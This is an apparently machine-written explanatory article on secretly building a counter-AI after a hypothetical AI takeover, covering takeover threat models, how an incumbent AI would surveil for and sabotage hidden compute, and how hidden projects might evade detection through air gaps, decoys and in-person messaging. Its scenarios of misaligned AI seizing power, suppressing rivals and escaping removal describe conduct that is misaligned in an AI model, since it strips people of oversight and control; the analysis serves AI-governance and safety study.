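# Building a rival AI in secret when an AI system already holds power

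## The situation: an AI in power and a rival built in secret

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or a few people acting through one, gains control of human society and the public cannot remove it by vote, argument or force. AI safety researchers have long studied how this might happen and how to prevent it, but have written much less about what people could do afterwards. A group of people might, for example, secretly build a second AI system whose aims humanity shares and use it to resist or replace the first. They would need specialised computer chips, data, electricity and skilled researchers. The AI in power would be watching the networks, supply chains and communications through which people normally obtain these things.

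The AI system already in power is the incumbent, and the new system people build against it is the counter-AI. An incumbent is entrenched when the ordinary ways of removing a ruler (elections, strikes, revolts, defeat by a foreign army) no longer work on it.

A takeover is less likely to be permanent if people can build a counter-AI. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Bostrom listed the checks on a badly run country today: competitors may overtake it, neighbours may invade it, some of its people may leave, and inventions from abroad may reach it. A bad ruler of the whole world would face none of these checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about a global government with advanced AI, which could last for an extremely long time because no other state would compete with it. Almost the only competition left would then be a rival that people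 build inside the ruler's territory. If such a project has a fair chance of success, a takeover might last for years or decades, but if the incumbent can always find the project, the takeover might last as long as the incumbent's machines do. The counter-AI also has to be trustworthy, because a second system with bad aims would only replace one bad ruler with another.

### Basic terms

Compute means computing power, and researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of the compute for modern AI comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which perform very many of these operations at once. Since companies sell many models of accelerator, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations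 a second. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, close to what 100,000 American homes use.

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data. Chips process an enormous amount of text or other material and gradually adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's predictions are good. The final numbers are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on far less hardware than training required. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would perform that many operations in a little over three weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend much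 of their time waiting for data.

An AI system is aligned when its aims fit what its developers and humanity want, and misaligned when its aims conflict with that. Here, a system has an aim if it reliably steers events towards some result, whatever goes on inside it.

### Three incumbents

What people could still do after a takeover depends mostly on what the incumbent needs from them.

**Incumbent 1 is a human government that rules through AI.** Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators today need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. AI systems loyal to one person could take over these jobs. Strikes and civil disobedience might then lose their force, and the leaders might stay in power indefinitely. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes one way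 this could happen. The team's guesses for the chance that a CEO becomes dictator this way range from 2% to 20%, if no AI takes over by itself. These guesses come from one small group and are not based on data.

People keep the most freedom to act under Incumbent 1. Rulers quarrel with each other, grow old and misread reports. Some of their officials may sympathise with the opposition, and unless the government rules the whole world, other countries still have chips and laboratories. But Forethought warns that people planning a coup might rely on AI systems that only appear loyal, and that their rule might last only until those systems seized power.

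**Incumbent 2 is a misaligned AI that still depends on human workers and institutions.** It may control the networks, the money and perhaps the weapons, but people still run the mines, power stations, ports and chip factories. It has to keep those people alive and working, which gives them leverage. They can refuse to work or work badly, and they remain close to the machines and skills needed to build a counter-AI.

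They may not know whom they are working for. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligent machine could rule so discreetly that people would hardly notice it in daily life. He was thinking of a machine, possibly a benign one, that subtly enforces certain background conditions, but a misaligned AI that needs human labour would have an even stronger reason to be discreet. People who do not know that an AI holds power have no reason to build anything against it.

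**Incumbent 3 is a misaligned AI with its own robots and industry.** It doesn't need human labour, so a strike would achieve nothing, and it has no economic reason to keep people alive or free. Its factories make every new chip, so people could at best use hardware, models and knowledge that had stayed out of its reach since before the takeover.

How soon an AI could reach this position depends largely on the price and skill of robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots that match humans at all physical tasks would still require significant technical progress. People under Incumbent 2 lose their leverage when robots can do their work, so a hidden project has only as long as that progress takes.

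### Why a first AI would suppress later ones

An AI in power might try to stop rivals even without malice because, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) puts it, "power is useful for almost any goal one has". Whatever its goal, an AI is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist, keeps that goal and controls resources. Theorists call this instrumental convergence. A second AI with similar ability and different aims would threaten the first one's survival, aims and resources at once, in a way that people without such a system could not.

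Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The term is neutral, and a democratic world republic could be one. A singleton's defining powers, in his account, include the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. He argued that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superior technology to keep others from catching up, especially in the fields that matter to its security. For an AI in power, AI research would surely be the most important of those fields.

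He went on to suggest that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once it had formed, provided that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed far enough to stop internal challengers from emerging. He does not try to show in his short note that they will, and he names cryptography as a technology that could work against strong centralised control. A secret counter-AI project would be an internal challenger of this kind.

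A common reply to the many people who doubt that software could hold down all of humanity is that an AI could do so through numbers alone, without superintelligence. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose an AI able to do any job that a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. That is fewer than the roughly five billion people of working age, but the copies could earn money to buy more hardware. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, there will be millions or billions of copies working around the clock by 2030.

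The inputs to these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. A tenfold overestimate would still leave the incumbent with tens of millions of workers, far more than the number of analysts human intelligence services have ever had. A counter-AI would start far behind, since a hidden site with 10,000 H100e could run only about 100,000 copies on the same assumptions.

The argument assumes that the copies would act together, which Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) disputes. According to this essay, minds and polities unify only while they pursue narrow actions against outside resistance, and they become incoherent again when the resistance ends. An AI that had ruled unopposed for decades might therefore split into factions, and one of them might tolerate a rival or even help it. But the evidence for this comes from people and states, and it may not apply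 well to copies that share the same weights and so begin with the same aims. If the essay is right, discovering a hostile project would also reunite the factions by giving them outside resistance.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that an AI with several objectives need not seek power over the world, because it has diverse resource requirements and more factors to weigh. This may be a good reason to think a takeover less likely, but it has little force once a takeover has happened, because the incumbent has then shown that it does seek power. The paper also accepts that, if progress is very fast, a superintelligence able to disable its competitors might gain permanent control.

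Suppressing rivals could still be hard. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay about AI systems that follow human orders, considers a world where progress is fairly slow and the first system has no miraculous weapons. That system would have to break into the computers of existing projects to sabotage them, then set up elaborate worldwide monitoring to prevent new ones. According to the essay, the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. One commenter replied that winning and staying ahead require the same abilities, since new AIs would displace a winner that could not block them. If so, any incumbent that has lasted for some time is probably good at monitoring, and people planning against it should not assume it is only average.

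### What researchers have and have not studied

Few works directly address building a rival AI in secret. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) observed that much has been written about alignment and prevention, but very little about what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. His framework covers events that people can still manage. It prescribes automated circuit-breakers for accidents and graduated countermeasures against an adversarial system, both of which depend on people still controlling working institutions.

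The closest research concerns how governments that agree to limit AI development could find out if one of them secretly broke the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into checking what each party declares and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. It outlines six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes, and warns that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify many agreements even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and that with serious effort they could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years.

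*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for and sets a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper does not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents, though it judges that the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

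*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group has also modelled how China might cheat. According to a comment under its follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort with a year's head start could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100e before any allowance for later detection. In the post, the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this modelling and disagreement within the team. A separate estimate of around a million chips counts those without a known owner, while this one counts what a powerful state could take, so the two do not corroborate each other. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, explain its relative confidence by saying that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that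 states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

Other papers are narrower still. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines only one way to evade an agreement, putting the computers under the sea.

These results on hiding sites from treaty inspectors also help in judging whether a counter-AI could be built in secret, but they need adjusting because they all assume the watcher is a state that follows rules. Baker and colleagues want verification to protect confidential models and data, exempt any project smaller than thousands of chips running for months, and require several parties' approval before any enforcement, because verification without limits could itself concentrate power. An AI already in power would have no reason to accept these limits. It could read private messages, track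 small purchases and act on suspicion alone, whereas the 0.1% to 1.4% estimate measures what China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The treaty studies also usually assume that the party in hiding is a government with territory, a budget and security services, while under an AI in power it might be a few hundred people with none of these.

For these reasons, an incumbent could probably catch at least as much as states could. However, whistleblower programmes depend partly on people who report violations because they believe in the agreement. Few people would feel that way about a misaligned AI, although some would still inform out of fear or for money. Treaty inspectors can also enter buildings openly, which would be hard to arrange for an incumbent that hides its own existence. The treaty research fits Incumbent 1 best, since a human government would inherit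 the satellites, agencies and informers that states have now. It fits Incumbent 3 worst, because no state has ever watched a population with a workforce of machines that it owned.

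## What an AI in power could watch, and how it would find a hidden project

A search for a hidden project has five steps. The searcher collects traces, links the ones that belong to the same person or place, ranks the suspects, inspects the most likely ones and acts on what it finds. Police forces, tax offices and arms inspectors work roughly like this. An AI in power would have far more data and labour than any of them, but a project could still survive if one of the steps failed.

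### Collecting traces

A secret project leaves traces because it needs things from outside. Its builders have to buy chips, transformers, cooling equipment and network cables, find a building, connect it to electricity and pay staff. Many countries publish some of the resulting records, such as company registers, building permits, customs data and job adverts. Inspectors could also check whether an organisation's payments add up, or ask suppliers of specialised data-centre parts who their customers are, as Baker and colleagues suggest for AI treaties. A large site also gives off heat that satellites can detect.

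An incumbent could add private records such as messages, bank payments, phone locations and camera footage, which are especially dangerous to a secret project because they last. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) quotes the journalist David Ignatius on a spy who leaves a package at a hiding place for a contact to collect a week later. Nobody sees the two together, but cameras have recorded both of them before and after, and analysts can go back to the footage at any time. The article appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* and gives the personal views of Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer. In the same way, one careless purchase could expose a hidden project years later. An incumbent could also search records from before the takeover, when most people had no reason to be careful.

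### Why human services ran short of people

Security services have long been able to collect more than they could read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much labour close surveillance took before computers could do much of the work. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 176 people. It also had around 189,000 informers, or roughly one for every 85 people. The informer count comes from DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), which reported a historian's upward revision of an earlier estimate of 174,000.

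Informers also needed supervision. The Stasi's Main Department XX watched the churches, the arts and the political opposition. In autumn 1989 it had 461 staff, and more than 200 of them handled a little over 1,500 informers, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the ministry's files. Nearly half the department therefore worked on handling informers, with about seven informers each.

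At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, watching eight billion people would take about 45 million employees. No government could hire that many, but a tenth of the 300 million AI copies estimated in the previous section could do two thirds of the work. The comparison holds for reading, listening and comparing records, but much less for work on the ground, because software cannot stand outside a building or open a door.

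Mulligan expects the same shift. Security services have struggled to pick a few signs of espionage out of a mass of innocent data, and AI can now do much of this sorting without people. He describes systems that recognise faces, transcribe recorded speech and judge whether someone under surveillance might have exchanged something with a passer-by in the street. Such a system could then identify the passer-by and start watching them too. Mulligan extrapolates much of this from existing technology and makes few claims about what intelligence services already do.

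### Linking traces to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the linking step directly in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, to see whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can work out who is behind an anonymous account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others.

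The system found 67% of the people who could be found (its recall), and 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so running the agent on a million accounts would cost between $1 million and $4 million.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The models summarised every account, picked the 100 most similar to each profile, chose the best match and rated their confidence. With 99% of their matches correct, the models found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, first used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

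Recall at 90% precision fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, from 68.3% with 1,000 to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would be about 27% with 100 million, roughly a thousand times more than they tested.

Real dissidents would be harder to find than these users, who had published their identities and may never have tried to hide. The researchers say their tests may overstate recall for this reason. People who write more are also easier to find. In a separate test on film discussions, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for users who mentioned one film in both samples to 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more.

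The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), which concerns scientists who submit papers without their names, criticises earlier studies for leaving identifying clues in the text and for failing to separate test papers from training data. Its own experiments allowed the models a few guesses at who the author was, and the results led the researchers to question whether reviewers can still be kept from knowing whose work they read. Memorisation hardly matters for judging an incumbent, since an AI that has already read everything people published would be better at identifying them.

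According to Lermen and colleagues, the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make the work cheaper. An incumbent could use them to list nearly everyone who has written about training large models, including people who used a false name. It could then watch that group closely, which is much easier than watching everybody.

### Ranking suspects

Rare targets are hard to find even with good tests. Suppose one building in a million hides a secret project. A cue, such as an unusual pattern of electricity use, flags 90% of real sites and only 0.1% of innocent buildings. The searcher gets a list of about 1,000 innocent buildings, with a 90% chance that the real site is also on it. The chance that any one building on the list is the real site is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,000), or about 0.09%.

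The searcher might also have a second cue with the same error rates, perhaps from purchase records, and keep only the buildings that both cues flag. If the cues are independent, the second one flags 0.1% of the 1,000 innocent buildings, which leaves one. The probability that both cues flag the real site is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that a building on the new list is the site is then 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 1), or about 45%.

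Each independent cue multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900, so a few can overcome very long odds. Cues are independent if an innocent building that trips one is no more likely than other innocent buildings to trip the next. Heat and electricity use are not independent, because nearly all the electricity a building uses turns into heat. A cold store or bakery might trip both. If 10% of the innocent buildings on the first list also trip the second cue, 100 of them remain, and the chance that a building tripping both cues holds the project is only 0.8%.

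| Evidence | Innocent buildings left | Chance that the site is on the list | Chance that a listed building is the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 1,000 | 90% | 0.09% |
| Two independent cues | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Two overlapping cues (the second also flags 10% of the innocent buildings on the first list) | 100 | 81% | 0.8% |
| Three independent cues | 0.001 | 73% | 99.9% |

The best second cue therefore comes from a different kind of source than the first. Satellite images, bank records and an informer are unlikely to all wrongly point to the same bakery. Few human agencies can freely combine such sources, because different ministries, companies and countries hold them. An incumbent that controls the networks could combine them.

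Hiding a project from one source of evidence can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre under the sea so that satellites cannot see it. The state may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and the company's employees could reveal the site.

Lermen and colleagues also calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the models could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That would require naming a wrong person for no more than about one account in a million. The researchers measured such errors on about 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to tell an error rate of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. They acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare, so this result is much weaker evidence than the tests on known pairs.

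### Inspecting the suspects

The first cue cuts the search from a million buildings to about 1,000, though each of those has only a 0.09% chance of being the site. A searcher that can visit all of them will find the site nine times out of ten. Requiring two independent cues would reduce the search to about two visits but miss the site 19% of the time. When inspections are easy, the searcher does better to check everything on the longer list.

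Inspection is probably the step where AI helps least. Mulligan gives the example of a spy who leaves a memory card for someone in a discarded paper cup. He doubts that any surveillance system could tell such a rare cup from the others dropped in a city every day, and no security service can pick them all up. A service can, however, check every cup that a known or suspected intelligence officer drops. By the same reasoning, a project's staff would be much safer if the incumbent had no reason to suspect them.

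How hard it is to inspect a building depends on the kind of incumbent. A government that rules through AI has police officers and tax inspectors. A misaligned AI that depends on human workers could hire people who do not know whom they are working for. Mulligan similarly imagines an AI that pays passers-by a small fee to examine a piece of rubbish or take a photograph. An AI with its own robots could visit every building on the list, and perhaps all million, so hiding among innocent buildings would hardly protect a project.

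Interrogation could replace some visits, but it too would flag many innocent people when targets are rare. Mulligan cites an AI model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and he expects it to do worse elsewhere. If an incumbent questioned 10,000 engineers, one of whom worked on a hidden project, a model with 98% accuracy would wrongly flag about 200 of them.

### Acting on suspicion

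Baker and colleagues propose that treaty inspectors respond to unclear evidence of a violation in gradual steps. The inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or organisation more closely, then ask for access to information normally left private. In extreme cases they could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. States could also impose partial penalties, so that nobody could gain much from a series of small, ambiguous violations.

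An incumbent could skip most of these steps. Let *C* be what it loses by destroying an innocent building, *H* what it loses by leaving a real site alone, and *p* the chance that the building is the site. Destroying the building is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). A treaty inspector who thinks a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation needs a probability above 50%, so even two independent cues would not be quite enough. An incumbent that thinks a surviving rival is 10,000 times worse than destroying an innocent building needs only about 0.01%, so it would act on a single cue and destroy all 1,000 buildings without visiting any.

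The result depends on *C*, which would not always be small. A misaligned AI that needs human labour would wreck factories and warehouses it relies on. If it rules in secret, a thousand unexplained fires in buildings with similar electricity use would also help people work out that something was hunting for computers. It might prefer milder measures, such as cutting off the power or having officials close a site over safety rules. A government would have to consider public anger, though a secure dictatorship might not care much. An AI with its own industry would lose the least, and if it had no use for the buildings, it might destroy them without any cue.

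The incumbent might also be able to stop a project without destroying anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that large AI projects are easy to sabotage. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, the paper argues, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished, and fear of this should discourage such attempts. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

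Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly open attacks. Spies would start by reading the developers' messages and breaking into their devices. Insiders or hackers could then quietly damage the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the finished model performed badly. Because training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, the victims might blame bad luck. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think the strikes would probably be unnecessary.

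They also consider whether a state could protect a data centre by burying it. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of building.

The argument applies only partly to a counter-AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are writing about huge projects in publicly known locations, and their cost figures are for the world's largest computing clusters. A much smaller hidden site would be cheaper to bury, and the incumbent would have to find it before bombing it. Physically separating the site's computers from all outside networks, known as an air gap, would also block ordinary hacking. But deterrence would not protect the project, because people hiding from an incumbent have no comparable data centre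 to threaten in return.

Some sabotage would work even against a site the incumbent could not find. Hendrycks and colleagues mention tampering with chip factories and poisoning training data. An incumbent that controlled the factories could put a fault into every new chip, and one that controlled the internet could corrupt files a project might download. Either would risk damaging the incumbent's own systems unless it kept clean chips and files for itself.

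### Why the search might fail

Noise is a project's main natural protection. Most of the numbers above depend on the searcher knowing how often a cue flags innocent buildings, but an incumbent may never have seen a hidden AI site and would have to guess what one looks like. If it guessed badly, its cue might flag only 20% of real sites, and visiting all 1,000 flagged buildings would miss the site four times out of five.

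People could also add noise on purpose. Mulligan imagines a country where some number of phone calls each day are worth intercepting. Its government uses AI to produce ten times as many realistic fake calls containing carefully written falsehoods. Only one call in eleven is then genuine, and the eavesdroppers may be worse off than if they had heard nothing. He argues that they would need a human source who knows which calls took place.

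Decoys have a similar effect on a search for buildings. Suppose nine decoys look exactly like the real site to both of the independent cues. The list then holds on average about seven decoys, one innocent building and, with 81% probability, the site. The chance that a listed building is the site drops from 45% to about 9%. But the number of visits rises only from about two to about nine, so the decoys help little unless each inspection is expensive. Paying for decoys and setting them up also leaves more traces, and the discovery of one would prove that there was something to hide. Disinformation probably favours the incumbent too, because it has more computers than the project for producing fakes and may control the channels through which they travel.

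Mulligan is more optimistic about older methods of communication, arguing that people who had lost control of AI and could no longer trust phones or email could still meet in person and pass hidden written messages. He thinks this argument gets stronger as AI comes to dominate people, but it assumes that AI has not exterminated or totally subjugated humanity, so it may fail under the harshest AI rulers. These methods would protect conversations much better than they would protect a building full of chips.

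The balance between hiding and searching may also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) gives one score to the technologies that help a state hide a nuclear weapons programme and another to those that help inspectors detect it. Its Relative Advantage Index is the hiding score minus the detection score. Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30, in the inspectors' favour.

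In their model, hiding improves smoothly because companies keep developing AI, 3D printing and design software for ordinary customers, while detection improves in jumps because governments tend to pay for better monitoring only after a crisis. A formula turns the index into a probability of detection, which never falls below 10%. With the standard settings, inspectors detect about 98% of attempts when they lead by ten points and only about 12% when they trail by ten. A small change in the index near zero therefore affects the probability far more than a large change far from zero.

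Allison and Herzog then compare three speeds of progress. If hiding technology doubles about every three years in its early growth, inspectors fall behind after a little more than six years, and the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 0.17 in the model. That number rises to 0.26 if the doubling time is 25 months and to 0.40 if it is seven months. A large early investment in detection cuts the slowest case almost to zero and the middle one to 0.13, but only lowers the fastest to 0.39. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores and most of the other values by judgement, and they present the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast.

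Its assumptions about speed would probably reverse under an AI in power. The incumbent would not have to wait for a crisis, a budget vote or another state's permission before it improved its surveillance. It could also restrict commercial products that might help a project hide, or build monitoring into them. Physical limits would still apply to its sensors, and new satellites, cameras and robots take time to build. The incumbent would probably be much better at finding hidden projects ten years after a takeover than soon after it, when it would still rely on equipment and agencies that humans had designed for other purposes.

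## The compute, data and time a rival AI would need

A small hidden site is harder to find than a large one, so a project's chances depend heavily on how many chips it needs. That number depends on what its builders want the counter-AI to do. They might want it to advise them, help with their research, defend their computers against the incumbent, or contest the incumbent's power openly.

A rival AI used only for advice would need the least compute, data and time. A group could ask an existing open-weight model what a new law will probably do, or how to treat an illness outside the incumbent's hospitals, and would not have to train anything. One desktop computer would be enough. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a review by a research institute that tracks computing and AI progress, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail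 the most capable systems by a year or less on several standard tests.

Using the model to help with research takes more chips, because the group would want many copies working at once and would probably train the model further on the group's research subject. At the computing power per copy assumed earlier, a hundred H100e could run about a thousand copies and would still fit in one room.

A model used for cyber defence has to find the flaws in the project's software before the incumbent does, so being half a year behind matters far more than it does for a model used for advice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the cyber skills of the best open-weight model six to seven months behind those of closed models, whose weights developers keep to themselves. The defenders' task is easier in one respect, since they only need to protect their own few systems.

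To challenge the incumbent openly, a rival AI would need to be close to it in ability and have enough copies to act in many places at once. Its builders would almost certainly have to train a new model on a large scale.

### A site with 10,000 H100e

*How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 H100e, so that is a reasonable size for an example. Such a site would draw about 13 megawatts. Its daily output is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed that goes into useful training (the utilisation), times the 86,400 seconds in a day. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for an H100-class chip and assume a utilisation of 15% to 35%. At 35%, the site delivers

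10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Comparable model | Time at 35% utilisation | Time at 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Llama 3 70B, slightly smaller | 33 days | 78 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 67 days | 5 months |
| 10²⁶ | Between GPT-4 and Grok 4 | 11 months | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 4.5 years | 11 years |

The 35% column is optimistic. Denain and Wu were estimating the cost of runs on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. A hidden site using a mixture of whatever chips it could get might have similar problems. On the other hand, the example counts operations on 16-bit numbers. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and Denain and Wu use a peak about 50% higher for that case, so the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about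 seven months. H100e is also a rough unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by peak 8-bit speed and warns that real performance can differ from the specifications.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of July 2026. Developers of closed models publish little about their training, so larger runs have probably taken place since. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grew fivefold a year for two more years, the site would need more than a century to match the largest run. Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP will also become more common, since Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten models would exceed that size by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

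The example site is tiny compared with the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Installing chips takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, and the site would have been less than 0.1% of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used the least of the five developers covered, about 615,000. The largest single data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and that record has doubled every seven months since.

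The world's stock also tripled during 2025. If it kept tripling every year, a site that could not add chips would lose two thirds of its share each year.

### Experiments before training, copies after it

The final training run is only part of the work. Developers first train small test models to compare methods, generate artificial training data, and often train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The share was below a quarter at all three companies, although their budgets for research compute were very different: about $5 billion at OpenAI, $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax.

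Spending on rented chips is a rough measure of chip time, which is limited at a site with a fixed number of chips. If the final run takes 10% to 23% of the chip time, the whole effort takes about four to ten times as long as that run. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would then occupy the example site for five months to a year, and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP for four to nearly ten years.

A project that copied known methods might need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this among companies that lag behind the leaders. MiniMax fits the pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and they conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax also had help that a hidden project would lack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, a practice called distillation.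 A project that sent millions of questions to the incumbent's models would reveal itself. It could distill a stored open-weight model instead, but its own model would then gain few abilities that the open-weight model lacked.

A counter-AI would also need chips to run on after training. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and running its models for users. At the example site, any chip running a copy could not be used to train the next version. An incumbent with 16 million H100e could run 1,600 times as many copies of a similar model as the site could. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that much of the rest probably ran systems such as advertising recommendations, image generators and biology models. An incumbent that needed the human economy might leave those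 systems running and have fewer chips for its own copies, but with only a tenth of its chips it could still run 160 times as many copies as the site.

However, a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could slow AI research even after AI systems do all of it. A thousand times as many researchers would therefore not make progress a thousand times as fast. These limits help the project more in research than in an open contest, where the incumbent could use its extra copies in separate places.

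### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better model designs, better training procedures and cleaner data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) measured this algorithmic progress from more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

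In two years, a run that takes the example site 11 months today would take about six weeks at the central rate, 12 days at the fastest and three and a half months at the slowest. The tests measured only how well models predict text, and the data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Current rates could therefore be quite different.

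Algorithmic progress makes very long runs wasteful. If a run would take *T* years with today's methods and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a project that waits *w* years before starting finishes after *w* + *T* ÷ *gʷ* years. The total is shortest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln *g* years, which is a little under a year if *g* is 2.8. For the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the site would therefore finish soonest by spending about 18 months on better methods and then training for about a year, which takes two and a half years in total instead of four and a half. Epoch AI uses a related model of opportunity cost to estimate how long training runs can sensibly become.

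The calculation assumes that the project keeps up with the world's rate of progress, which came from thousands of researchers at many companies. A hidden team would know everything published before it went into hiding, but afterwards it would rely mostly on its own discoveries. If its efficiency improved by less than about 25% a year, it would do better to start the long training run at once.

Starting from an open-weight model saves much more. If someone else has trained the model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the project saves the equivalent of 11 months of the site's work. It could then adapt the model with further training, as companies do. Denain and Wu think commercial models without a public release are probably mostly released models with a small amount of extra training. If the adaptation took 10²⁴ FLOP, the site would need about 12 days at 10% utilisation. The low utilisation allows for reinforcement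 learning, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training.

By June 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap would grow after a takeover, because the incumbent would keep improving its own models and have no reason to let anyone publish new weights. The comparison also covers only released models, and an AI capable of taking power might be well ahead of those.

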